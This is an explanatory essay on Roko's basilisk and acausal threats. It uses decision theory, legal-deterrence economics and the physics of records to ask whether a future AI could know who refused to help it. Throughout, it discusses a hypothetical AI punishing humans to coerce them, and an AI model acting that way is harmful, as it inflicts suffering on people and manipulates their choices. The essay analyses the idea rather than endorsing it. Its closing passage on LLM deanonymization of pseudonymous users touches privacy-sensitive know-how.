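# Can a future agent know who refused to cooperate with it, and does that limit acausal threats?

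## What is an acausal threat, and what must the later agent know?

An acausal threat is an agent's policy of harming people who refuse to do something, when the agent has no way to tell them about the policy. The threat can affect a person only if that person works out what such an agent would do and acts on the answer. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment in which a powerful future artificial intelligence punishes people who could have helped create it but did not. The target is the person whose choice the threat is meant to influence, and the later agent is the one that comes into existence after that choice and would do the punishing.

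Most arguments about acausal threats concern whether a later agent would have any reason to punish people who refused to cooperate with it. A more practical question is whether it could find out who they were. Their choices would be years or centuries old, and information is lost as people die and servers fail. Several informal writers have concluded that the information will be gone and that the threat therefore fails. Whether that follows depends on how the threat is supposed to work, which takes a little decision theory to explain.

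### Newcomb's problem and three theories of choice

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes it this way. An agent stands in front of a transparent box, A, that holds $1,000 and an opaque box, B, that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has already made her prediction and left. Should the agent take both boxes, or only box B?

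Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best causal effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* states that the probabilities of the outcomes depend on the option chosen, and that this dependence must be causal rather than merely evidential. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If p is the probability that box B is full, then box B alone is worth 1,000,000p dollars on average and both boxes are worth 1,000,000p + 1,000 dollars. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, since they are worth more whatever p is.

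Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Suppose the 99% accuracy applies both to agents who take one box and to agents who take both. An agent who learns that she took only box B can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. An agent who learns that she took both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 plus the guaranteed $1,000, or $11,000, so EDT recommends taking only box B.

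Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, also recommends taking one box, but for a different reason. It treats a decision as the output of a fixed procedure. The agent chooses the output that would be best, given that the same output occurs wherever that procedure is run or predicted. The predictor based her prediction on a model of the agent, and an accurate model produces the same decision as the agent, just as two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It is weaker, but still present, when the model is poor.

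EDT and FDT disagree about a case called the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. Standard EDT refrains from smoking, since smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. FDT smokes, because the lesion contains no model of the agent and FDT gives no weight to a purely statistical correlation. Under FDT, then, a mere correlation between a threatener and a target is not enough for an acausal threat. One of them must have a roughly accurate model of the other's reasoning.

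Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 39% of 1,071 philosophers favoured taking two boxes and 31% favoured taking one. Among 48 specialists in decision theory, 73% favoured two and 21% favoured one. Most of these specialists side with CDT on this problem, and acausal threats don't arise between agents that both follow CDT. This is only slightly reassuring, because an artificial agent would follow whatever theory its design gave it.

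### Alice and Bob

Newcomb's problem has one chooser and one predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a case with two choosers, a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. They sit in separate rooms and, without communicating, each cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Two CDT agents both defect and get $1,000 each, while two FDT agents both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

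*Acausal trade*, an article on the wiki of LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and artificial intelligence, describes a trade between two agents that cannot communicate. Each benefits by predicting what the other wants and doing it. The agents need not be alike or certain that the other exists, and one may live in the other's future. However, the article requires each agent to know that if it cooperates or defects, the other will know this, at least probabilistically, and respond in kind.

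An acausal threat is an acausal trade with a penalty in place of the benefit. LessWrong's account of Roko's basilisk simplifies the threat to two characters, Alice, who lives earlier, and Bob, who lives later. Bob is an algorithm that produces things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice knows Bob's source code exactly, so she knows this about him before he exists. If she is also certain that he will exist, she seems to have a reason to leave the money.

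Whether Bob punishes Alice for refusing depends on his decision theory. If he follows CDT, he sees that Alice made her decision long ago and that punishing her would only leave him worse off. He therefore doesn't punish her, and Alice can predict this by reading his code. If he follows timeless or updateless decision theory, two close relatives of FDT, he takes into account that Alice has, in effect, a copy of his code in her head. The same computation produces both his action and her prediction of it, so being an agent that punishes might be what made her comply.

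This is Newcomb's problem with the roles reversed. Alice is the predictor, since she forms a view of Bob and acts on it before he arrives. Bob is the chooser, and spending resources on punishment corresponds to giving up the thousand dollars. Unlike the usual chooser, who decides without knowing what is in box B, Bob has to know what Alice did, because his policy is to treat her one way if she cooperated and another way if she did not. He is more like a chooser whose boxes are both transparent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that FDT recommends taking one box there too, so seeing the contents need not by itself change an FDT agent's mind.

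In the example, Bob can easily find out what Alice did by checking whether the money is there. Her bequest is itself a record of her choice, and few choices leave a record this clear. A record here means a present physical state that is correlated with a past event and that someone can read as evidence of it.

### What Roko's post required

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong user named Roko posted the argument that is now named after him. It concerned a benevolent agent that would pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for the goals people would share if they knew more and had thought longer. Such an agent would want to exist as early as possible, since people die every day that it does not. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing certain people in its past, and he meant this as a reason never to build an agent of that kind.

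Roko's condition for punishment covered potential donors who knew about existential risks (dangers that could end humanity or ruin its future for good) and "who didn't give 100% of their disposable incomes" to reducing them. Retellings usually loosen this to anyone who had heard of the agent and failed to help it. Someone who knew about existential risks and gave 60% of her disposable income would be punished under Roko's version but might well be spared under the looser one. According to *Roko's basilisk*, a RationalWiki article that quotes more of the post, Roko guessed that the agent would punish a large part of those already trying to reduce the risks, "say, the least generous half", while people who ignored the problem would enjoy the new world undisturbed. Roko also thought that the agent would single out people who had considered this argument, because they had a better chance of modelling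 the agent in their heads.

Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, deleted the post and banned discussion of it under a general policy against spreading ideas that might harm their readers. The site lifted the ban in October 2015.

In a 2016 survey of the LessWrong community, with self-selected respondents, 142 of 1,606 said they had felt anxious about the basilisk, and another 189 said they had but added that they worry about everything. Most users of the site had rejected the argument when it appeared, mainly because an agent that already exists gains nothing by punishing anyone for the past.

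### Two links, only one of them acausal

One link in Bob's scheme runs from Alice's choice to how he later treats her. Whether or not she gives, her choice leaves traces, such as an entry in a bank's ledger, a letter of thanks or a friend's memory of a conversation. Some of these traces last, and Bob uses them to decide whether to punish her. Each step works by ordinary causes forward in time, as when a court convicts a man on thirty-year-old DNA.

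The other link runs from Bob's policy to Alice's choice, although nothing passes from Bob to Alice. Alice responds to her own model of a procedure that Bob will one day run. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the only connection between her model and Bob is that both depend on the same function. In *notes on can you control the past*, Soares writes that he does not think that he, the whole person, can control the past. His decision algorithm may have had an earlier instance in the predictor's model, and the box is full because the algorithm takes one box. Bob likewise does not act on Alice directly. Any influence his policy has on her comes through the copy of his reasoning that she ran at the time.

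People often confuse the objections to the two links. The objection that the future cannot cause the past applies to the link from policy to choice, while the objection that the evidence will have perished applies to the link from choice to punishment. No theory of rational choice solves the second problem, because Bob would learn the same things about Alice from the same archive whether he followed CDT or FDT. He could try to predict her choice instead of looking it up, as agents in an acausal trade must do when they can never observe one another, but he would still have to build his model of her from whatever traces she left.

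The links are connected through Alice's expectation. Bob's evidence lies in the future when she makes her choice, so she can respond only to what she thinks he will find out. If she is sure that no information about her will survive, the threat gives her no reason to cooperate, even if Bob later finds a complete archive. She may also cooperate because she wrongly believes that everything will survive, when Bob would have known nothing.

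### What Bob would have to find out

Bob needs to know enough about Alice to tell her apart from everyone else who lived when she did. He also has to harm her, or something whose suffering she cared about when she chose.

Bob needs to know what she did. In the bequest example, the answer is yes or no. Roko's actual condition depends on the proportion of her disposable income that she donated, so Bob would need a list of her donations, her income, and some way of deciding how much of it was disposable. He would also need reason to think that the list was complete, since the offence is a failure to donate, and an unrecorded donation would look the same to him as no donation.

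The later agent must know what Alice knew. A person who had never heard of existential risks falls outside Roko's condition, and punishing her would add nothing to anyone's incentives, because the threat works through the target's reasoning and she never did that reasoning. The looser version requires showing only that Alice had read about the dangers of artificial intelligence, while the stricter version requires showing that she had thought through this particular threat.

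Finally, Bob may need to know why Alice chose as she did. Roko's condition doesn't mention motives, and an agent that applied it literally could ignore them. But motives matter because they affect whether a threat can work. Alice may have kept her money because she thought the whole argument was mistaken, because she had resolved never to give in to threats of this kind, or because she needed it to pay for her sick mother's nursing. In the first two cases, the threat had no influence on her, and Bob gains nothing from a policy of punishing people like her. Or she may have given everything out of concern for other people, and would have done so even if she had never expected Bob to exist. If Bob wants to punish only where punishment could have made a difference, he must tell these cases apart, and some of them may differ only in what Alice was thinking.

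### The argument from lost information

The case against acausal threats that starts from the later agent's ignorance rarely appears with its steps written out. It seems to run like this:

1. A threat gives a person an incentive only if the way the later agent treats her depends on her own choice.
2. Her treatment can depend on her choice only if the later agent has information about that choice.
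3. By the time the later agent exists, that information will be lost.
4. So the threat gives her no incentive.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to deny one of them. Premise 1 seems true in the case Roko described. If Bob punishes everybody, or nobody, or a tenth of humanity drawn by lot, Alice fares no worse by refusing than by paying, and she keeps her money. The word "own" matters, though, because an agent might base its treatment of individuals on what a whole group did. Premise 2 is nearly true by definition. If Bob's treatment of people varies with their choices by more than luck, then he had information correlated with those choices, whether from a record or a prediction.

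The conclusion is also limited to incentives. It does not rule out a later agent that enjoys cruelty and punishes people on bad evidence or none. Such an agent would not be making an acausal threat, however, and cooperating with it in advance would not protect anyone.

The remaining premise, premise 3, is a claim about archives and physics, and it is the one stated most confidently in the informal versions. The RationalWiki article says that accurately simulating a dead person would take an enormous amount of data that would no longer exist and "could not be reconstructed without reversing entropy". Bryant, in the newsletter piece *INFOHAZARD*, calls the basilisk physically impossible because of chaos. He argues that an error of 0.00001 in a humidity measurement eventually ruins a weather forecast, so no computer could simulate the universe well enough to recover what people did. Others online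 make the same argument by saying that the agent would have to be a Laplacean demon, a being that knows the state of every particle.

These versions support the claim that a later agent could not reconstruct the past perfectly. That may well be true, but premise 3 is the stronger claim that the information about Alice's choice will be gone, which doesn't follow. A bank, for example, can establish whether a transfer went through in 2010 without knowing the state of any particle. Weakening premise 3 to "some of the information will be lost" does not save the argument, because partial information can still make a refuser likelier to suffer than a helper, and we can calculate how much likelier she must be for the threat to work. Some people who took the threat seriously seem to have realized that premise 3 might be false. RationalWiki reports that a few LessWrong posters tried to work out how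 to erase the evidence of their own lives so that no future machine could reconstruct them.

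## How accurate must the later agent's knowledge be?

Suppose Alice is deciding whether to make a donation that would cost her c dollars. If Bob, the later agent, punishes her, she suffers a loss equivalent to L dollars. She thinks there is a probability q that Bob will exist and carry out his policy. Bob has imperfect evidence of what she did, so he punishes her with probability t if she refused (the hit rate) and probability f if she helped (the false-alarm rate).

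If Alice refuses, she keeps her money and her expected loss is qtL. If she helps, she pays c for certain and still runs some risk that Bob will punish her by mistake, so her expected loss is c + qfL. Refusing is worse only if qtL is greater than c + qfL, which rearranges to

q(t − f)L > c.

Bob's accuracy matters only through the difference t − f, the rate at which he punishes refusers minus the rate at which he punishes helpers. Statisticians call this difference Youden's index and use it to rate medical tests. It is 1 if Bob never makes a mistake and 0 if he punishes helpers as often as refusers. An agent that punishes everybody therefore has an index of 0, even though it punishes every refuser.

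Suppose c is 1,000 and L is 1,000,000. Then q(t − f) must be greater than 0.001. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure q and the penalty could be anything.

| Probability that Bob exists and punishes (q) | t − f must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.002 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 1, which is impossible |
| 0.0001 | 10, which is impossible |

At q = 0.01, Alice can do better by helping even if Bob's knowledge is poor. If he catches only 35% of refusers and wrongly punishes 20% of helpers, refusing costs her $3,500 on average, while helping costs her $3,000, including the $1,000 donation. At q = 0.0001, she does better to refuse even if Bob knows exactly what she did, because the expected penalty is at most $100 and the donation costs $1,000.

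The calculation assumes that q is the same whether or not Alice helps. Roko's threat doesn't quite fit this assumption, because donations are supposed to make the agent more likely to exist, or to exist sooner. A helper would then raise her own risk of being punished by mistake. One donor's effect on q is probably tiny, but unless f is 0, this effect weakens the threat a little.

### Predictors that are barely better than chance

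Newcomb's problem has the same form. Taking only box B means giving up $1,000, which corresponds to c. Finding box B empty means missing $1,000,000, which corresponds to L, and q is 1 because the predictor certainly exists. If the predictor is right with probability a about both one-boxers and two-boxers, then box B is empty with probability a for an agent who takes both boxes and 1 − a for an agent who takes only box B, so t − f is 2a − 1. An EDT agent takes only box B if (2a − 1) × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000, so a must be greater than 0.5005, which is slightly better than a coin toss.

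Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call it a "common misconception" that such problems arise only with a perfect predictor. Their example is an artificial agent whose programmers know it well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. Soares and Fallenstein also think it prudent to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with an opponent who makes the same choice as oneself 90% of the time. In their game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. At 90%, cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2.

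The break-even point in that game is 75%, compared with 50.05% in Newcomb's problem. Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 and the other player's defection lowers it by 2, so t − f must exceed one half, whereas in Newcomb's problem it must exceed only one thousandth. The accuracy a predictor needs therefore depends on the stakes, and a threat with a severe penalty and a small demand needs very little accuracy.

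A predictor can also have a high overall success rate without distinguishing between people who choose differently. If 99 people in 100 take one box, a predictor who always predicts one box is right 99% of the time. But she fills the box for everyone, so t − f is 0 and nobody has a reason to leave the thousand dollars behind. Similarly, if most people refused, Bob could be right about most people by assuming that everyone did.

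Decision theories differ on whether a predictor's accuracy should matter. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) draws Newcomb's problem as a diagram in which the agent's decision rule influences both her choice and the prediction. A CDT agent imagines changing her choice without changing the rule, so the prediction stays fixed and t − f is 0 for her, however accurate the predictor is. EDT and FDT agents both let the prediction vary with the choice.

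The same disagreement would arise for Alice if Bob relied on evidence from before her choice. A diary she wrote at fifteen might suggest that she would grow up to refuse, but refusing at forty does not change what is in the diary. If she follows CDT, she should count only the traces that her choice produces, such as a bank's record of the donation. Such traces give even a CDT agent a reason to help, because they link her choice to the punishment through ordinary causation.

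### The economics of legal error

Courts also try to deter people using imperfect evidence, and economists have modeled how court errors affect deterrence. Ivan Png published the standard model in 1986, and Polinsky and Shavell (2008) summarize it in *law, public enforcement of*. In this model, a person commits a wrongful act if her gain is greater than the resulting increase in her expected fine. Among people the authorities detect, courts acquit some who are guilty and convict some who are innocent, so this increase is proportional to 1 minus the rate of wrongful acquittals minus the rate of wrongful convictions, which is t − f. A rise of one percentage point in either error rate therefore weakens deterrence by the same amount.

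Punishing more innocent people makes a threat weaker. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, give an example with a $50 fine and a 50% chance of convicting a criminal. The expected fine is $25, which deters anyone who would gain less than that from the crime. If the court also convicts 10% of innocent people, an honest person faces an expected fine of $5. Committing the crime then adds only $20 to a person's expected fine, so people who would gain between $20 and $25 are no longer deterred.

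Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, argued that convictions based on mistaken identity do not lower deterrence. If a court can convict anybody of someone else's crime, people face that risk whether or not they commit crimes themselves, so it doesn't affect their decision to commit one. Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that when a court convicts the wrong person, the actual offender goes free, so the guilty are less likely to be punished.

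Both points apply to Bob. Suppose that each file in his archive has a 10% chance of carrying the wrong person's name, and that he judges people only by their files. Let r be the proportion of files that belong to refusers. A refuser's hit rate is 0.9 + 0.1r, because she may receive another refuser's file, and a helper's false-alarm rate is 0.1r. The 0.1r cancels, as Lando expected, but t − f is 0.9 rather than 1 because Alice's conduct has no effect on what happens to her a tenth of the time.

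Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested the model on students in Milan. Each could take €10 from another participant and risk a €10 fine. Without errors, a thief broke even, and 29.2% of the 48 students in the first study stole. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 81.3% stole. When every thief paid the fine but half of the honest students paid it too, 86.5% stole. In both conditions with errors, t − f was 0.5 and stealing left a student €5 better off on average than not stealing.

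In a second study, 144 other students made one decision each, and the gap was wider. When thieves could escape, 75.0% stole, compared with 91.7% when honest students could be fined. Rizzolli and Stanca attribute this to risk aversion. Honest students who might be fined stood to lose their only €10, while thieves who escaped gained a second €10, which mattered less to them. When the experimenters changed the starting sums to reverse these stakes, 94.4% stole when thieves could escape and 77.8% when honest students could be fined.

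The participants were students playing for small sums, so the percentages are weak evidence of how anyone would respond to a catastrophic threat. The effect of risk aversion probably doesn't apply to Alice either. The amount a person could steal in the experiment was as large as the fine, whereas Alice's donation is a thousandth of her penalty. If Bob punishes her, she ends up almost equally rich whether she helped or refused, so the two errors should matter about equally.

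### The most that the evidence allows

Bob's hit rate (t) and false-alarm rate (f) depend on both his evidence and his rule for when to punish. Both rates are higher if he punishes on slight suspicion than if he demands proof. But his evidence limits how large t − f can be, whatever rule he uses.

Let x stand for everything that remains of Alice's choice when Bob investigates. R(x) is the probability of finding x if she refused, and H(x) is the probability of finding it if she helped. Bob's rule gives each x a probability s(x) of punishing her. His hit rate is the sum of s(x)R(x) over all the possible findings, his false-alarm rate is the sum of s(x)H(x), and so

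t − f = Σ s(x)[R(x) − H(x)].

Findings that are more likely after a refusal add to this sum, and findings that are more likely after a donation subtract from it. Bob therefore maximizes the sum by always punishing on findings that add to it and never on findings that subtract from it. This maximum is the total variation distance between R and H, which equals half the sum of |R(x) − H(x)| over all findings x. It is 0 if every finding is equally likely after a donation or a refusal, and 1 if no finding could follow both.

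Here is an invented example in which Bob has only a bank's ledger to go on.

| What Bob finds | Probability if she helped | Probability if she refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ledger with her donation in it | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| A ledger without her donation | 0.10 | 0.38 | +0.28 |
| No ledger | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The bank sometimes fails to enter a donation and occasionally enters someone else's under Alice's name. The ledger has also probably disappeared. Bob's best rule is to punish Alice if he finds a ledger without her donation, which still gives t = 0.38, f = 0.10 and a difference of 0.28. That is nearly three times what the threat needs at q = 0.01.

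Bob might instead scale the penalty to the strength of the evidence. Sarel (2020), in *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?*, models judges who convict in doubtful cases but impose a lighter sentence, and finds that American defendants who were later exonerated had received lower sentences than other convicts. Lighter penalties for doubtful cases can improve on a badly chosen all-or-nothing rule, but they cannot beat the best one if L is the most that Bob can inflict. If s(x) is the penalty as a fraction of L, the sum and its maximum are the same as before.

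A more intelligent agent also cannot exceed the maximum by analysing the evidence more cleverly. Any analysis starts from x and produces some result y. If Bob then decides based on y, the analysis and the decision together are a rule for punishing based on x, and the maximum already covers every such rule. Information theorists call this kind of result a data-processing inequality. The same holds if Bob simulates Alice from the same traces. Intelligence can help him find the best rule, for instance by working out which traces a refuser would be more likely to leave. It can also help him find traces that others would overlook, but those were already part of x.

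Decay is also a kind of processing, so the total variation distance between the traces left by helping and those left by refusing cannot rise as the traces fade. Copying a record may slow any decline.

### A threat can work and still be unfair

Bob could catch most refusers and still punish mostly innocent people, and one might expect his threat to fail for that reason. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 1,000,000 refused and everyone else helped. If Bob catches 90% of refusers and wrongly punishes 5% of helpers, he punishes 900 refusers and 49,950 helpers. Fewer than 2% of the people he punishes had refused.

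This would be unacceptable in a court, but t − f is 0.85, so each person still has a strong incentive to help. Alice compares what will happen to her if she refuses with what will happen if she helps, and the number of other people who refused affects neither. If the proportions were reversed, with 999,000 refusers and 1,000 helpers, more than 99.9% of those punished would have refused, but Alice's incentive would be the same.

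So it may well be true that the agent would mostly punish the wrong people, but this need not be a reason to think the threat fails. Punishing the wrong people does matter morally, and it may matter to Bob.

### What mistakes cost the punisher

Every punishment uses some of Bob's resources. In the example, he carries out 50,850 punishments to reach 900 refusers, or about 56 per refuser. If punishing someone means running a long and detailed simulation, this might take up a large share of even a powerful agent's resources.

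Bob may also care about the people he harms. The agent in Roko's post was supposed to be benevolent, so it would count the suffering of 49,950 helpers against its policy. The judges in Sarel's model mind punishing innocent people, and mind it more when the penalty is more severe. They weight this concern by the probability that the defendant is innocent, which is more than 98% for the people Bob would punish. A judge who minded at all strongly would let nearly all of them go.

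Mistakes of this kind reduce q, because an agent is less likely to carry out a policy if it finds the drawbacks too great. But Bob can instead demand better evidence. Suppose a stricter rule gives him a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. He now punishes 300 refusers and about 100 helpers, so three quarters of those he punishes had refused. t − f has fallen from 0.85 to just under 0.3, which is still enough at q = 0.01. How far he can reduce his mistakes this way depends on whether any of his evidence is strong enough to rule out nearly all the helpers. In the ledger example none of it is, because even his best rule punishes a tenth of them.

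False alarms can also drive people away. Polinsky and Shavell note that wrongful convictions discourage people from useful activities where they might be mistaken for wrongdoers. In Roko's version of the threat, only people who know about existential risks can be punished. If Bob often punishes helpers by mistake, people are safest if they never learn about these risks, and he loses potential donors. Those who already know can't choose this, but they can avoid telling their friends.

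Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, points out that frequent wrongful convictions also make a criminal record less meaningful. This would matter to Bob only if others were watching and drew conclusions from whom he punished. An agent that was indifferent to innocent suffering and had plenty of resources and no audience could tolerate a very high error rate.

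### Enormous penalties and tiny probabilities

A punisher can make up for poor evidence with a heavier penalty. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, observe that a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection deters a risk-neutral person as much as a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance, since the expected fine is $1,000 in both cases. The same trade-off applies to Alice. At q = 0.0001, a penalty of 1,000,000 could not deter her, but a penalty of 1,000,000,000 would if t − f were greater than 0.01. If the penalty L has no upper limit, some penalty is large enough to deter her whenever q and t − f are both above zero.

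This is a version of Pascal's mugging, a problem that Yudkowsky named in 2007. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's retelling, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him twice the money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the promised reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, despite the small chance Pascal gives him of keeping his word. Someone who reasons this way will give money to anybody who promises a large enough reward, which suggests that the reasoning is flawed.

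The main reply is that the probability should fall as the stakes grow. If q falls in inverse proportion to L, qL stays constant, and if q falls faster, larger threats are weaker. The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason to expect this fall when a great many lives are at stake. Few people can be in a position to decide the fate of so many others, so any one person is correspondingly unlikely to be in that position. Yudkowsky objected that this would require people to reject strong evidence that they were.

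Hanson's argument helps less when the threat is to make one person suffer longer or more intensely. But in an acausal threat, no mugger states the penalty. Alice has to imagine it, and she can always imagine a worse one. Imagining a penalty a thousand times larger gives her no evidence that an agent would inflict it, and such an agent would need more resources and stranger goals, so she has no reason to keep q the same as she raises L.

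Another response is to limit how bad any outcome can be in the calculation. If the limit is equivalent to losing $1,000,000,000, a demand for $1,000 fails whenever q is below one in a million, even if Bob knows everything. But additional suffering then hardly counts beyond some point, which many people find hard to accept. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the general problem, but most regard paying the mugger as a mistake that needs explaining.

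### How much of the record would have to disappear?

Suppose that t − f is 0.9 if Bob has an intact record and 0 if the record is lost, and that the record is equally likely to survive whether Alice helped or refused. If it survives with probability v, then t − f is 0.9v overall. With a donation of 1,000 and a penalty of 1,000,000, the threat works at q = 0.01 if v is greater than 1/9, and at q = 0.5 if v is greater than about 1/450. At q = 0.0001, the threat fails even if the record is certain to survive.

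Lost records therefore defeat the threat only if they bring t − f close to zero, unless q is already so small that the threat was weak or had failed anyway. They don't protect against the reasoning in Pascal's mugging, because a large enough penalty outweighs any partial loss of information. A person who worries about the threat on those grounds would do better to question the reasoning than to rely on records being lost.

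A missing record is itself evidence of refusal if refusers are more likely than helpers to lose or destroy their records. If the last row of the ledger example is changed so that the ledger is missing for 60% of helpers and 90% of refusers, punishing everyone without a ledger gives t − f = 0.3, slightly more than Bob got from the ledger before. The LessWrong posters who wanted to erase the evidence of their lives would have needed many helpers to erase theirs too.

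## What do ordinary records preserve of a person's choice?

A footprint on a beach is evidence that someone walked there only because the sand was smooth beforehand. If a crowd had already churned up the sand, the same hollow would be very weak evidence. Physicists and philosophers call the smooth sand a ready state, meaning the condition of a recording system before an event changes it. *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law* (Wolpert and Kipper, 2024) gives photographic film as another example. Film starts out blank, so anyone who finds an image on it can infer that light from some scene reached it.

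A bank's ledger works the same way. It has no line for Alice's donation until the transfer adds one. If Bob finds the line a century later, he can infer the transfer, as long as he has reason to believe the bank didn't fill its ledgers with invented donations.

A ready state need not be blank or tidy. Wolpert and Kipper imagine a visitor to a cave who finds that fallen stones on the floor spell "Help!". Stones that fall from a roof land at random, so somebody must have moved them. Mlodinow and Brun (2013) point out in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time* that the ready state need not even be a standard one. A computer can store a message in memory that already holds another pattern by flipping a stored bit wherever the message has a 1. Anyone who knows the old pattern can recover the message.

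### Why there are no records of the future

The basic laws of physics work almost equally well in both directions of time, so it is not obvious why a beach has footprints from the past but none from the future. Wolpert and Kipper explain this by starting with the tide, which turns many different patterns of sand into a single smooth surface. It can do this only by increasing the total entropy (roughly, the disorder) of the waves and the sand together, and the second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy increases towards the future. We can therefore rely on the tide having smoothed the beach into its ready state at some earlier time, but we know of nothing that would let us interpret today's sand using a later ready state.

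Mlodinow and Brun reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They describe a box with two chambers and most of its gas particles in the left one. A turnstile between the chambers moves one notch whenever a particle crosses. Comparing its current position with its starting position gives the net number of particles that have crossed, and comparing it with its position at some future time gives the net number that will cross by then. The turnstile therefore seems to be a memory of the future as well as the past.

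Suppose, though, that someone slightly changes the positions of the particles. If she changes them at the start, the particles take different paths but the turnstile still counts them correctly. If she changes them at the end and calculates backwards, almost any change produces a history in which the particles were never crowded on the left. If the turnstile were a memory of the future, it would be accurate for only one exact future. Mlodinow and Brun compare this to a camera chip that can record only one scene, and say it shouldn't count as a memory.

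Wolpert and Kipper object to building the second law into the definition of a memory, since the definition then assumes part of what it is supposed to explain. In APS Physics' *Why We Can’t Remember the Future*, the physicist Lorenzo Maccone raises a similar worry that Mlodinow and Brun let the memory track the gas in only one direction of time. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) expresses doubt that the second law is enough to explain the asymmetry of memory. These disagreements are about why the asymmetry exists, so they don't affect what Bob could find in an archive.

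Bob may have records of what Alice did, but Alice can only predict what Bob will do. *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* illustrates this asymmetry with the weather. Forecasts need enormous computations and become unreliable after about a week, while a record of last week's weather takes almost no computation and can last for millennia. Bryant's objection from chaos therefore applies to an agent that has to calculate the past from the present state of the world, but not to one that has a record of it.

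### Payments, omissions and reasons

A donation leaves records in several places. Alice's bank and the charity's bank each record the transfer, the charity adds it to its accounts, and Alice may get a receipt and claim a tax deduction. If she writes about the donation in public, other people may quote her and web archives may copy the page. Most of these records exist so that someone can check them later.

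Refusing to donate leaves no entry in the ledger, and neither does a donation that a clerk forgot to record. Let k be the probability that a donation leaves an entry that Bob can find, and suppose that no refuser has one. If Bob punishes everyone without an entry, he punishes every refuser (t = 1) and wrongly punishes a proportion 1 − k of helpers (f = 1 − k), so t − f = k.

*Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (Sober and Steel, 2013) measures the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. It cites a proposal to call evidence strong when this ratio is at least 8. If Alice refused, a missing entry is certain. If she helped, it has probability 1 − k, where k is the probability that her help would be on record. The ratio is therefore 1/(1 − k), so by that standard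 a missing entry is strong evidence that Alice refused only if k is at least 0.875, which requires Bob's records to be nearly complete.

The threat itself can work with much less. With the same stakes as before and q = 0.01, it works whenever k is greater than 0.1. At k = 0.2, Bob would punish four fifths of the helpers by mistake, but each person would still be better off helping.

Roko's original condition is easier to check in one respect. It required people to give all of their disposable income, and Alice probably spent any money she kept on something else. A receipt for a holiday is then direct evidence that she fell short. Bob doesn't need a complete list of her donations; he only has to decide that the holiday was a luxury. The looser version requires only that she helped in some way, so her holidays are irrelevant and Bob again has to look for an absence of help.

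Alice's knowledge of the threat leaves patchier evidence. If she argued about it on a forum, her comments show that she understood it. If she only read about it, a server log or browser history may show that her browser loaded the page, but not that she finished reading it or took it seriously. If a friend explained it to her in person, there may be no record beyond their memories.

Her reasons are even harder to recover. Some have causes that leave records, such as bills if she kept her money to pay for her mother's nursing. But her opinion of the argument, or a resolve never to give in to threats, may leave a trace outside her head only if she wrote it down or told someone, and people aren't always right or honest about their reasons. Otherwise, the only record is her memory, which is ordinarily lost when she dies. Wolpert and Kipper think human memory probably depends on a ready state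 too, though they note that the physical details of how the brain stores information are largely unknown.

How much this matters depends on what Bob requires evidence of before he punishes someone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that payment records alone give him a t − f of 0.9. If he also requires evidence that the person knew about the threat, and this survives for 40% of those who did, t − f falls to 0.36. If he requires evidence of their motives as well, and this survives for 5% of them, it falls to 0.018, which is too little at q = 0.01. Multiplying the percentages assumes that each kind of evidence survives independently of the others and of whether the person helped. The loss of private reasons therefore protects Alice against an agent that requires evidence of motives, but t − f stays at 0.36 for an agent that requires only evidence that she knew about the threat.

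### Putting names to anonymous writing

People often discuss their beliefs and motives under pseudonyms, so some of the best evidence about them has no name attached. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts. They collected 987 LinkedIn profiles that their owners had linked to from accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, they tried to match each profile to its account among about 89,000 candidates.

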